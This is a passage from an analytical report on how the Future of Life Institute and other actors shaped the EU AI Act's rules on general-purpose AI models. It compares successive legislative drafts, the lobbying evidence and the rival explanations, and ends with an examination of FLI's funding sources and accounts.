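FLI credited Axel Voss with an earlier version of its proposal, and the dates support this. Voss wrote the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), dated 2 March. FLI cites it in its March paper, so Voss's amendment came first. FLI had complained about the treatment of general systems seven months earlier but had not proposed articles for them.

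FLI took other ideas from Parliament. In its March paper, it credited the industry committee with versions of its requests for legal and other support for companies in testing schemes, an EU-wide testing scheme, and monitoring of general-purpose AI by the AI Board. It also backed Voss's proposal to add the word "significant" to the ban on manipulation, but opposed another of his additions.

The industry committee's rapporteur and Axel Voss both had their own reasons to put duties on developers. In a draft opinion published by the European Parliament (2022), the rapporteur aimed to help start-ups and encourage "value chain responsibility". Voss wanted to close the gaps between large and small companies, according to an amendment listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)*. A politician who wanted to protect European start-ups had reason to shift more of the work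 to American developers without FLI suggesting it.

Parliament's lead negotiators were slower to act. Tudorache had favoured few exclusions at the March 2022 hearing, where FLI and others spoke. But the draft report that he and Benifei produced a month later contained no amendments on general-purpose AI, as Open Future noted.

The final opinion of Voss's committee, for which he was rapporteur, covered general-purpose AI and gave the original developers a limited set of obligations (European Parliament, 2022). It exempted open-source systems unless somebody charged for them or for related services, according to Open Future's *JURI opinion includes GPAI but exempts open source AI systems* (2022). FLI's draft articles had no such exemption.

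In June 2022 MEPs tabled more than 3,000 amendments to the lead committees' report, and Parltrack lists 491 on the Act under Voss's name. FLI's phrase "multiple intended and unintended purposes" would be a good sign of borrowing, because neither Slovenia nor France used it. It remains to be established whether the phrase appears in any of those amendments or in the comments that governments sent to the French presidency in early 2022. Governments' comments from autumn 2021 are too early to contain it.

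### Parliament's Article 28b

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. In a new Article 28b, it gave duties to the providers of foundation models, whatever their customers used the models for. The GPT-4-class developer would have had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law
- use only training data that it had examined for suitability and bias
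- reach appropriate levels of "performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity"
- limit the model's use of energy and other resources
- document the model and give customers instructions that helped them comply
- set up a quality management system and register the model.

Because the model generates text, the developer would also have had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training. Open-source developers would have had the same duties, because the "limited exception" that Parliament's committees had added for open-source components did not cover foundation models. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* criticised the exception as too narrow.

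Parliament's text was closer to what FLI wanted than anything the Council had produced. Developers could not avoid their duties through what they wrote in their instructions for use, and they had to consider risks to society as well as to individuals. However, Parliament did not require an outside assessment. It mentioned involving independent experts only as one possible way to identify risks and evaluate models.

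The list includes "corrigibility", an unusual word for an EU law. It is a term from AI safety research for how readily people can correct a system or shut it down, so somebody familiar with that research probably suggested it. FLI may have been the source, but its 2022 draft articles don't contain the word, and other organisations in Brussels knew the same research.

Parliament's definitions offer better evidence of borrowing. Besides foundation models, Parliament defined a general-purpose AI system as one that people can use in and adapt to many applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed". Eight months earlier, Gutierrez and colleagues had written "for which it was not intentionally and specifically trained". The two phrases share eight consecutive words, and the wording is distinctive. It could easily have reached Parliament through the joint letter of October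 2022, in which FLI and nine other groups sent MEPs almost the same definition.

Parliament's definition of general-purpose AI is the closest match in an official text to wording that FLI had published first. Unless an earlier amendment turns up with the same phrase, Parliament probably took it from FLI, directly or through someone else. But the definition had little effect, because the duties in Article 28b applied to foundation models, which Parliament defined differently. In July 2023 FLI asked for the duties to cover all general-purpose systems, which would have made the definition important. FLI's new definition combined the Council's and Parliament's wording, so it included some phrases that FLI had published earlier.

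### The chapter in the final law

Negotiators had still not settled the rules on foundation models when they prepared for the fifth trilogue in December 2023. The presidency's note (Council of the EU, 2023) listed twelve topics for political agreement, three of which needed separate papers: foundation models, governance, and the Commission's power to make further rules.

A draft for the trilogue, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), already had much of the final law's structure. It exempted open-source models from all but certain obligations, which appear to correspond to the final law's duties on copyright, training data and systemic risk. FLI had wanted its definition to include open-source software with no such exemption.

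Regulation 2024/1689, the final Act, deals with general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 56. Under Article 53, every provider has to:

- document the model, including how it trained and tested it, and give this to the authorities on request
- give companies building on the model the information they need to understand it and comply with the Act
- have a policy for respecting EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

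Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, with the same open-source exemption.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware against attack. Article 56 provides for codes of practice.

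The ten-person recruitment firm is still the provider of a high-risk system, but it now has a right to a description of the model's abilities and limits, and to information about the type and origin of the training data. It does not get the data themselves, so it still can't check them for bias directly.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model draws on several sources. It mentions training on large amounts of data "using self-supervision at scale", a phrase that Stanford researchers had used to define foundation models in 2021. In July 2023, FLI asked the negotiators not to make large-scale data a condition, and the final text gives it only as an example. FLI also suggested replacing Parliament's "distinctive tasks" with "a wide range of distinct (downstream) tasks", and the Act has "a wide range of distinct tasks". FLI may have prompted that change, but "distinctive" was an odd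 word choice that any careful editor could have corrected.

The table follows the GPT-4-class developer through each text.

| Text | Developer's main duties | Check before release | Ways to avoid the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Almost none; tell people when they are talking to a chatbot | None | Not needed |
| Slovenian presidency, November 2021 | No new ones | None | Not needed |
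| FLI, March and May 2022 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; other high-risk requirements as far as possible; assess misuse and new risks; inform customers; register | Notified body | None |
| French presidency, May 2022 | Most high-risk requirements; register; monitor the system; help customers comply | Developer's own | Exclude high-risk uses, or be a small or medium-sized company |
| Council, December 2022 | All high-risk requirements, in a form the Commission would decide later | Developer's own | Exclude high-risk uses, or be an independent small or medium-sized company |
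| Parliament, June 2023 | Reduce risks; examine data; meet safety and security standards; document and register the model | Developer's own; outside experts optional | None |
| Final Act, 2024 | Document the model; inform customers; publish a data summary; test for and reduce systemic risks; report incidents; secure the model | Developer's own | Persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, which removes only the extra duties |

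### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Under Article 51 of the final Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications.

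By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. That gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10²⁵, or twice the threshold.

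Computing power is a practical trigger because a developer can estimate how much a model will use before training begins. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, so a newer model below the threshold can be more capable than an older one above it. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and lets a developer argue that its model above the threshold is an exception.

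FLI had not asked for a computing-power threshold in its 2022 draft articles or its trilogue paper, although its May 2022 paper includes a graph of the computing power behind leading systems. In July 2023, Brakel and Uuk asked for a single class of general-purpose AI and objected to dividing it by business model. A division by computing power is harder to game, but it still creates two tiers.

Most of the harms described in FLI's 2022 papers came from GPT-3 or systems built on it, but a model of that size would fall below the threshold today and have only the basic duties. The duties that best fit FLI's concern with extreme risks apply to a class of models that FLI had not proposed.

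### Requests won and lost

| FLI's request | In the final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI by default | Every general-purpose model on the EU market, whatever its use; fewer duties for most open-source models | Adopted |
| Six duties for all developers | Information for customers from nearly all; risk assessment and cybersecurity only for models with systemic risk | Adopted in part |
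| Assessment by a notified body | Developers evaluate their own models | Refused |
| Original developer stays responsible after others adapt its system | It keeps its duties for the model but is no longer the provider of the adapted system | Adopted in part |
| "Know your customer" checks | No such duty | Refused |
| No exemption for excluding high-risk uses | No such exemption for models | Adopted |
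| A strong, independent AI Office | An office with strong powers, inside the Commission | Adopted in part |

The Act imposes most of the duties in FLI's Article 4a on developers of GPT-4-class models, including those on foreseeable misuse, new risks and cybersecurity. It requires much less of developers of smaller models. The Act has no general accuracy requirement for models and does not require developers to enter them in the EU database, though the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk.

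FLI wanted an outside body to approve every system before its release, and it clearly failed to get this. A recital in the final law mentions "independent external testing" as one way to test the riskiest models, but only "as appropriate". The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but only if it lacks the information to judge compliance or wants to investigate systemic risks.

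The Act mostly requires developers to give information to their customers, rather than collect it from them as customer checks would. Brakel and Uuk had also suggested requiring developers to build in automatic logs and customers to report dangerous events to developers. The closest provision in the Act is the duty to track and report serious incidents, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

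The exemption that FLI called a loophole no longer applies to models, but a smaller version still applies to systems. If another company turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, Article 25 requires the original provider to help it comply, unless that provider has clearly specified that nobody may make such a change. This exemption matters less to the recruitment firm than it would have under the Council's text, because the developer still owes the firm information about the underlying model.

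FLI got an AI Office with authority over general-purpose models, including powers to demand documents and restrict a model's sale, but not an independent agency. Developers do not have to share their release plans, although they must give notice of a model above the threshold, which gives the office some early warning. Researchers did not get the right of access to advanced models that FLI wanted. The Act instead creates a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the office to possible systemic risks.

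FLI did best on requests that many others shared. Parliament, digital rights groups and associations of small firms also wanted the law to place duties on developers. FLI lost outright on the notified body and customer checks, which had far fewer supporters. If FLI had unusual power over the text, at least one of its more distinctive requests would probably have been adopted.

### The duties in force

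The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a model will usually count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. GPT-3 would qualify. A company that adapts somebody else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The recruitment firm could therefore fine-tune the model on job applications without taking on the duties of a model developer.

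The code of practice, which the Commission published the same month, included some of the outside testing that FLI had asked for and the Act had left out. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. Signing is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign can show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

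In 2026 the EU negotiated an amendment to the Act. The two sides agreed on a text on 6 May, and national ambassadors confirmed it a week later, according to the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026). In April the presidency was still seeking room to compromise on five points, none of which concerned the duties in Articles 53 and 55, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2026). The closest was whether the AI Office or national authorities should supervise a system whose provider also developed its underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The GPT-4-class developer therefore appears to have the same duties as under the 2024 text, and the amendment mainly affects who supervises the products it builds on its own model.

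## Witnesses, opponents and other explanations for the outcome

Comparing drafts can show that a request became law, but not who persuaded the drafters. The best evidence of that would be testimony from participants. Few of them have spoken publicly about FLI, and most who have told the story had a stake in how it was told.

### What insiders said about FLI

The best-known testimony comes from a November 2022 article in Politico's European edition. According to NEWS.am's summary, Politico found that FLI had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act over the previous year, that Google and Microsoft had ended up on the losing side of FLI's arguments, and that most people thought FLI had been effective. Kai Zenner, digital policy adviser to Axel Voss, is the only insider the summary quotes by name. He called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and credited them with "legal and technical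 expertise", and thought they were "sometimes a bit too worried about technology" but raised a lot of good points.

Zenner was well placed to judge FLI's work, since he worked for Voss, the MEP whose draft opinion contained an early version of FLI's proposal. He also had no obvious reason to flatter FLI. But he was describing the quality of its work, and an MEP's office can find a lobbyist competent and still do only what it had already planned. Nothing in the quoted remarks suggests that Voss changed an amendment because of FLI.

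The article is more useful because of its date. ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month, so FLI's later prominence did not color what Politico's sources said. Still, the article may have overstated FLI's role, because a small group with money from Elon Musk beating Google makes a better story than one group among many getting part of what it wanted.

The article also gave the Commission's ban on manipulative AI as an example. Mark Brakel thought the ban had loopholes because it covered only "subliminal" methods, and Tudorache was by then pushing for a wider ban. The final Act extends the ban to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Other groups had also criticised the word "subliminal", so, as with general-purpose AI, it is hard to attribute the change to the Future of Life Institute.

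FLI had published its own version of events six months earlier. When the French presidency proposed rules for general-purpose AI, Jones (2022) reported the news in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* under the headline "France backs major FLI position". Strictly, Jones claimed only that France agreed with FLI, though readers could easily take this as a claim of credit. Jones added that FLI and Lilian Edwards of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had just held a workshop on the subject for parliamentary assistants. Risto Uuk explained there what general-purpose systems were and made concrete proposals for regulating them.

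The workshop can't explain the French text, because the assistants worked for Parliament and French officials were drafting for the Council. It may have mattered more in Parliament, where MEPs tabled their amendments the following month. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a Corporate Europe Observatory report, quotes an assistant who said that successful lobbyists prefer to meet assistants, since "it is the assistants and the political advisors that do the drafting". If FLI influenced Parliament in 2022, contact with assistants is a likely route, and it left few records because assistants did not have to publish their meetings.

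FLI claimed more once the law was in force. In its *Annual Report 2024*, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre told supporters that the Act was a milestone "that we helped shape through years of dedicated policy work". They did not say which part FLI had shaped or how, and their account of the Act does not mention general-purpose AI. Charities write annual reports partly for donors, and dozens of organisations in Brussels could say they "helped shape" the Act.

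Another campaign group, ControlAI, lists the defeat of the late-2023 exemption among its achievements on its page *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*. FLI, Amnesty International and a group of German AI experts all opposed the exemption in the same few weeks. Crediting one group over the others would require knowing of a negotiator who changed position, and why.

Parliament's two lead negotiators have described the Act's history to Euronews, and one of them, Tudorache, traced it back to the Commission's expert group on AI, Ursula von der Leyen's promise of a law in 2019 and a special committee of Parliament in 2020. These events explain why the EU had an AI law, but not why the law covers general-purpose AI. Parliament's briefing, *Artificial intelligence act*, lists the new general-purpose AI provisions among the Council's changes. Politicians rarely credit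 lobbyists for their laws, so FLI's absence from such accounts is only weak evidence that it had no influence.

### The case for leaving general-purpose AI out

On 27 September 2022, ten associations led by the software trade association BSA, also known as the Software Alliance, issued a joint statement urging the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI altogether (BSA, 2022). It argued that regulating such systems would go against the Act's principle of matching rules to risk, impose "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations" on developers of low-risk AI, harm open-source projects and slow Europe's adoption of AI.

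The first argument, that rules for general models break with a risk-based approach, assumes that all the risk lies in how people use a system, which was in dispute. If a flaw in a model carries over to every product built on it, rules for the model are consistent with that approach. The word "retroactive" presumably refers to customers who choose a high-risk use long after the developer has finished training. This is a real difficulty, and FLI tried to address it by asking for compliance only as far as possible. The open-source argument was the strongest, because volunteers who publish a model for anyone to download cannot monitor what people do with it.

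Both sides claimed to speak for small firms. Microsoft created BSA in 1988. Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of the alliance's members to sign the statement. The alliance advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small firms. Another association, Allied for Startups, did sign. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, although it says they have no vote and that it forms its positions with its member associations. Allied for Startups fairly pointed out that many European start-ups would themselves fall under the proposed rules.

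Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023) reports that a year later, on 29 September 2023, about fifteen industry associations, again including BSA, wrote to Parliament and the Council. They asked the negotiators to concentrate on high-risk uses and to avoid strict requirements for general-purpose systems. This was a smaller request than the industry had made the year before, and it seems the associations no longer expected to keep such systems out of the law.

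### Counting meetings and reading the companies' papers

Corporate Europe Observatory published the most detailed research on this lobbying, in February and November 2023. It campaigns against corporate influence, so it has an interest in showing that such influence works, but it publishes its methods and many of its documents.

For the first report, Schyns obtained papers from the Commission and from Sweden's representation in Brussels through freedom of information requests, and interviewed about a dozen people close to the negotiations. Parltrack, a site that collects Parliament's data, supplied records of 35,287 published meetings between MEPs and lobbyists. The 1,012 meetings that concerned AI involved 551 lobbyists. Google had the most, with 28, followed by the consumer organisation BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14. EDRi had 11. FLI was not in the top ten, all of whom had at least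 nine.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, the second report, repeated the exercise for 2023, up to 12 October, and added senior Commission officials.

| | MEPs, 2019 to January 2023 | MEPs, January to October 2023 | Senior Commission officials, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meetings on AI | 1,012 | 277 | 97 |
| With companies and trade associations | 565 | 185 | 84 |
| With civil society | 130 | About a tenth | 12 |

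The figures for MEPs are too low because most MEPs did not have to report meetings. Some of those who were required to report did so only after Schyns contacted them, and the far-right Identity and Democracy group reported no meetings. The count also includes any meeting about AI, even if it did not concern the Act. It is good enough to show that companies had far more access than non-profits, but access did not guarantee success. Google had 28 meetings and still could not stop the Council from including general-purpose AI.

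The companies' papers are more informative. In April 2022, at a Politico conference that Google sponsored and where Benifei and Voss also appeared, the Google vice president Marian Croak argued that general-purpose models should not have to meet the rules for high-risk systems. That July, Google complained to the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden to GPAI providers", which suggests that the French articles, despite their exemptions, would have placed some burden on a large developer. Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. In September, the US government sent the same presidency a non-paper warning that duties on general-purpose AI providers would be very burdensome and in some cases impossible to meet.

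Schyns also obtained minutes from the Council. The Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose AI, "as only high-risk use is regulated", but it supported a definition once France had proposed its rules. At a meeting on 17 May 2022, some governments welcomed France's proposal, while others wanted general-purpose AI left out. The minutes Schyns describes do not show who brought about the earlier change in France's position.

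In February 2023, Schyns's organisation concluded that the technology companies had got what they wanted, because the Council had left the details to later Commission rules. Schyns thought it highly unlikely that the trilogues would produce strict obligations. Three months earlier, Politico had described Google and Microsoft as losing. The Council's text partly supported both views, since it nominally applied all the high-risk requirements but postponed them all. Schyns's forecast proved largely wrong, because Parliament adopted binding duties for foundation models in June 2023 and most of their substance survived into the law.

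### Where the companies won

In *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory credited lobbyists with winning a concession from Parliament in the spring of 2023. In March, Benifei and Tudorache had proposed classing as high-risk AI that writes complex text without human oversight. MEPs recorded 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month that year. Voss objected that the proposal "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". Parliament then dropped the proposal and wrote separate duties for foundation models.

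The order of events fits the claim but doesn't establish it, since Voss could easily have reached that view without help from Microsoft. If asking for the French text first isn't enough to credit FLI with it, the same standard should apply to Microsoft's influence on Voss.

The evidence about outside inspection is better. By October 2023 the negotiators were considering regular checks by independent auditors for the most capable models, which is close to what FLI had sought since its draft Article 4b. Microsoft had sent governments a paper asking them to remove "references to independent experts" from the duties on foundation models, and in August the US government had suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The final Act lets developers evaluate their own models. Something else might still explain this, such as the shortage of qualified auditors or the opposition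 of France, Germany and Italy, but a documented request to governments and a matching result are more evidence than anyone has found for most of FLI's requests.

The large companies disagreed about a separate tier for the most capable foundation models. On 13 October Microsoft proposed that the rules cover only those models, four days before the press reported that the negotiators were working on such a tier. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier. The final law has a top tier, as Microsoft wanted, but it also places duties on the less capable models that Microsoft had wanted to exclude. Meta sent governments a 134-page table that set its own wording for dozens of provisions beside the three institutions' versions. FLI's Brussels team had three people in late 2022 and could hardly have produced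 work on that scale.

### France, Germany and their start-ups

France wrote the first duties for developers of general-purpose AI and then, eighteen months later, tried to remove the duties on foundation models. In between, the French developer Mistral was founded in 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks. Its adviser Cédric O helped to organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs. In Germany, Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, met the entire government at a cabinet retreat in August 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. After talks with French and Italian officials and industry in October, the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI".

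This reversal bears on what FLI achieved in Paris. FLI had been in touch with France early in 2022 and celebrated the French text that May. If its reasoning persuaded French officials, the effect was short-lived. A simpler explanation is that rules for developers did little harm to French interests in 2022, when nearly all the developers were American, as FLI itself pointed out, and that those interests later changed.

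Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, makes the start-ups the main explanation for the final deal. This is an undergraduate thesis from Peking University, so it deserves less weight than published research, but it is one of the few attempts to test explanations for these rules against each other. Wang used process tracing, which means reconstructing the chain of events in a single case and checking which causes fit each step. The thesis divides the period into three phases:

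- **June to December 2022:** the Council looked for a workable method and made limited compromises.
- **December 2022 to June 2023:** lobbying by large technology companies peaked, but Parliament's text became stricter.
- **June to December 2023:** Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments entered the debate, and the negotiators gave way.

Wang argues that the start-ups succeeded where Google and Microsoft had failed because they had direct access to their own governments, which found their information more credible and also wanted European technological independence. This contradicts Corporate Europe Observatory, which saw the second phase as a victory for the large companies. Wang's account fits the texts better, since Parliament's text ended up with firm duties that the companies disliked.

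However, Wang exaggerates the retreat that followed. Wang writes that the December deal only encouraged self-regulation for the great majority of general-purpose models, but Article 53 binds nearly all of their developers. Corporate Europe Observatory similarly judged that the three governments' front "proved largely successful". The governments did get weaker rules than Parliament wanted, but they failed to get what they had asked for, which was no binding rules on models beyond a model card.

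The thesis also starts too late for a study of FLI, because the French presidency had already drafted its articles on general-purpose AI by June 2022. The start-ups can help explain why the duties are lighter than Parliament wanted, but not why the Act includes them.

### What researchers have measured

The main academic study of interest groups and the Act, *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023), covers an even earlier period. It analysed 505 submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation from companies, non-profits, research institutes, trade unions and other organisations based in the EU. It compared how worried respondents were about AI and how strict they wanted the rules to be, and used regression analysis to test whether the answers varied with the type of organisation and the strength of its country's AI industry.

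All types of organisation expressed concern and supported some mandatory requirements, but businesses were less concerned and wanted laxer rules. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, which fits what happened in 2023, when France and Germany had start-ups to protect.

The study makes FLI look less unusual. An organisation that wanted strict, binding rules in 2020 was in the mainstream of non-business opinion, and even companies accepted that there would be a law. But Tallberg and colleagues did not measure whether organisations got what they wanted. The consultation also took place before the Commission published its proposal, so it could not show who wanted to fill the gap in it. FLI was probably not in the sample, because it had no European office at the time.

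Other researchers have focused on companies. Padeiro's master's dissertation examined how Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied the Council over the Act. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes how researchers at four universities searched news articles for signs of corporate capture, in which public bodies come to serve companies' interests, and identified 27 patterns. Such methods suit the study of firms that want weaker rules, but are harder to apply to a non-profit that wanted stricter ones and often shared the aims of the politicians it lobbied.

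### How much ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT is the most common explanation for the Act's rules on general-purpose AI. Haber (2024) wrote in *Fortune* that it had almost derailed the law (*I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act*). Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the proposal at the Commission, told the Swiss newspaper NZZ that ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and fuelled "apocalyptic scenarios", according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*.

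Mazzini knew the file as well as anyone. But the proposal he drafted had no rules for general-purpose AI, so he had a reason to blame the trouble that followed on sudden pressure rather than on an oversight. Silicon Continent mentions FLI's pause letter straight after the "apocalyptic scenarios", but it is unclear whether Mazzini mentioned the letter himself. If the letter did add to the alarm, FLI affected the negotiations, though in a way it would be unlikely to present as a success.

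The amendments that MEPs tabled in June 2022 allow a better test, because they record what the political groups wanted before ChatGPT. Schyns sets out the positions of five:

- The Greens and the Left wanted to class any system with undetermined uses as high-risk.
- The centre-right European People's Party wanted developers to pass a limited assessment, covering risk management, data, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
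- The liberal Renew group wanted developers to meet only the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- The European Conservatives and Reformists wanted no duties on general-purpose systems as such.

Four of the five already wanted developers to have some duties. ChatGPT therefore cannot be the reason that Parliament took up the question.

Renew's three requirements are those of Article 15, which Tegmark had presented to MEPs in March as the main remedy. The group's negotiator, Svenja Hahn, and her colleagues explained that their amendment followed a Council proposal, and the French text included the same requirements, so FLI need not have been the source. If it was, the result was mixed, because FLI had offered Article 15 as the core of a longer list, while Renew wrote that developers should "only" have to comply with that article.

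ChatGPT seems to have changed minds on the political right. In April 2023, both negotiators for the Conservatives and Reformists signed an open letter in which twelve Members of the European Parliament promised rules for foundation models, citing the public's new access to powerful AI. Their group had not wanted such rules ten months earlier.

It also settled the matter quickly. At the start of 2023 Parliament's negotiators were still setting general-purpose AI aside for separate discussion, and Schyns expected them to postpone it as the Council had. By 13 April, Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) treated it as certain that the law would cover models such as ChatGPT, though not how it would cover them. That was four days before the MEPs published their letter, which supports the view that they were mainly announcing a decision already made.

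FLI's pause letter had come out about three weeks before that, so it could have contributed. Tegmark told China Daily (2023) that a key goal had been "to mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". The MEPs' reply would count as a success by that standard. But he was answering their charge of alarmism when no laboratory had agreed to pause, and it suited him to describe the goal that way.

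ChatGPT's release explains much less about the Council, since the French articles came before it. Whatever persuaded the Council to cover general-purpose AI happened in late 2021 or the first half of 2022. Uuk is right that the release did not reveal the problem, but his account does not show whether FLI or somebody else got the Council to act on it.

### Other groups with the same demand

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, and Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) were among the researchers behind the *GPAI Policy Brief* (April 2023). These researchers are sometimes grouped with FLI because they too opposed an exemption. The brief argued that general-purpose AI is much more than chatbots, that its models carry risks companies cannot deal with effectively at the final application stage, and that regulators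 should therefore oversee the whole life of a product.

FLI had made the second argument since 2022, but the people behind the brief were clearly not just repeating FLI's lines. On definitions, the brief recommended the Council's wording as a good model because it was broad, whereas FLI's staff had warned that it might cover a simple statistical formula. The two groups also had different motives. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, supported the brief by saying that people should focus on regulation "rather than being distracted by hype".

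The brief came too late to get general-purpose AI into the law, since France had drafted articles on it eleven months earlier. But it is evidence that, at least in 2023, Parliament would have heard the case for regulating developers from well-known researchers even if FLI had had no office in Brussels.

ALLAI and Voss are the more serious rivals to FLI for credit in the months before the French text. FLI credited both with ideas it used in its own papers, so even by its own account the demand did not depend on FLI. By March 2022, however, FLI had a complete set of draft articles and staff with time to promote them.

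## Critics of FLI's money and ideas, and the replies

FLI could keep people in Brussels throughout the negotiations because a few rich donors paid for its work. Critics have objected to both the donors and FLI's ideas, though few wrote about the amendments FLI proposed to the AI Act. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decision-making, was mostly responding to the pause letter. Vitalik Buterin, FLI's largest donor, complained in 2026 about its political work in general.

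### Who paid for FLI

Elon Musk was FLI's first large donor. He funded an early programme of academic grants, which FLI's *Finances* page describes as the world's first in AI safety, and announced $10 million for it in January 2015. Tax filings collected by ProPublica, an American news organisation, show that FLI received about $13.5 million in contributions from 2014 to 2020, so Musk was probably its biggest donor in those years. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker with close ties to the effective altruism movement, gave between $100,000 and $250,000 a year from 2017 to 2020. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI and has sat on its board ever since, has also donated, but the finances page gives no amount.

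FLI was still small in 2020, when it received $481,825. In 2021 Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave it a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. Its creators had sent him half of their supply to promote it, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. FLI's tax filing for that year records $665,882,523 in non-cash gifts. The filing doesn't name the donor, but InfluenceWatch attributes that sum to Buterin. FLI also lost $123.6 million on asset sales that year, presumably because the price of the tokens fell before it could sell them.

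FLI's accounts for the next few years are easy to misread.

| Year | Contributions | Spending, including grants | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |

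FLI appears to have lost or given away about half a billion dollars in 2022. Its *Statements of Financial Position* shows that it lost $150.8 million on investments and gave $372.7 million to other charities. About half of the grant money went to two organisations that FLI had set up. Kindora, a database of grants, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million for the Future of Life Foundation. Lightcone's 2022 US tax filing, republished on the website Siviq, lists Max Tegmark as president, Anthony Aguirre as secretary and Tallinn as a director, and shows that the foundation ended the year with $147.7 million.

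Lightcone has since been funding FLI. It gave about €38.5 million in 2025, nearly everything FLI received in gifts, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). In 2024 it gave about €20.2 million of the €20.3 million FLI received in gifts, according to an earlier version of the entry.

Donated investments also explain InfluenceWatch's low figure of $624,714 for FLI's 2023 income. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* include $4.25 million of these gifts that year. Subtracting them from FLI's total contributions leaves exactly $624,714, so leaving them out makes FLI look much poorer than it was.

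FLI has disclosed all of this, but in different places. Its finances page names Buterin and explains that part of the gift serves as an endowment but doesn't mention Lightcone, while its German register entry names Lightcone but not Buterin. Someone who looked FLI up in the register would see that an unfamiliar foundation provided almost all the money. They would need American tax filings to learn that FLI's directors had run that foundation and that FLI had supplied its funds. FLI does not appear to have broken any rule, but the public learns little from a list of funders if the only name on it is a related organisation.

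### The gift and the work in Brussels

Buterin's gift was far larger than anything FLI spent on lobbying the EU. FLI put its EU advocacy at €446,619 in 2024, and at that rate the gift would have lasted more than a thousand years. FLI's American tax filing for 2024, also on Siviq, lists $1,573,199 for policy work in Europe and $36,665 for lobbying there. American tax law mainly counts attempts to influence specific legislation as lobbying, while the EU's definition also includes research and public campaigns. Even the $1.6 million, which probably includes work on autonomous weapons, was only 9% of FLI's spending that year.

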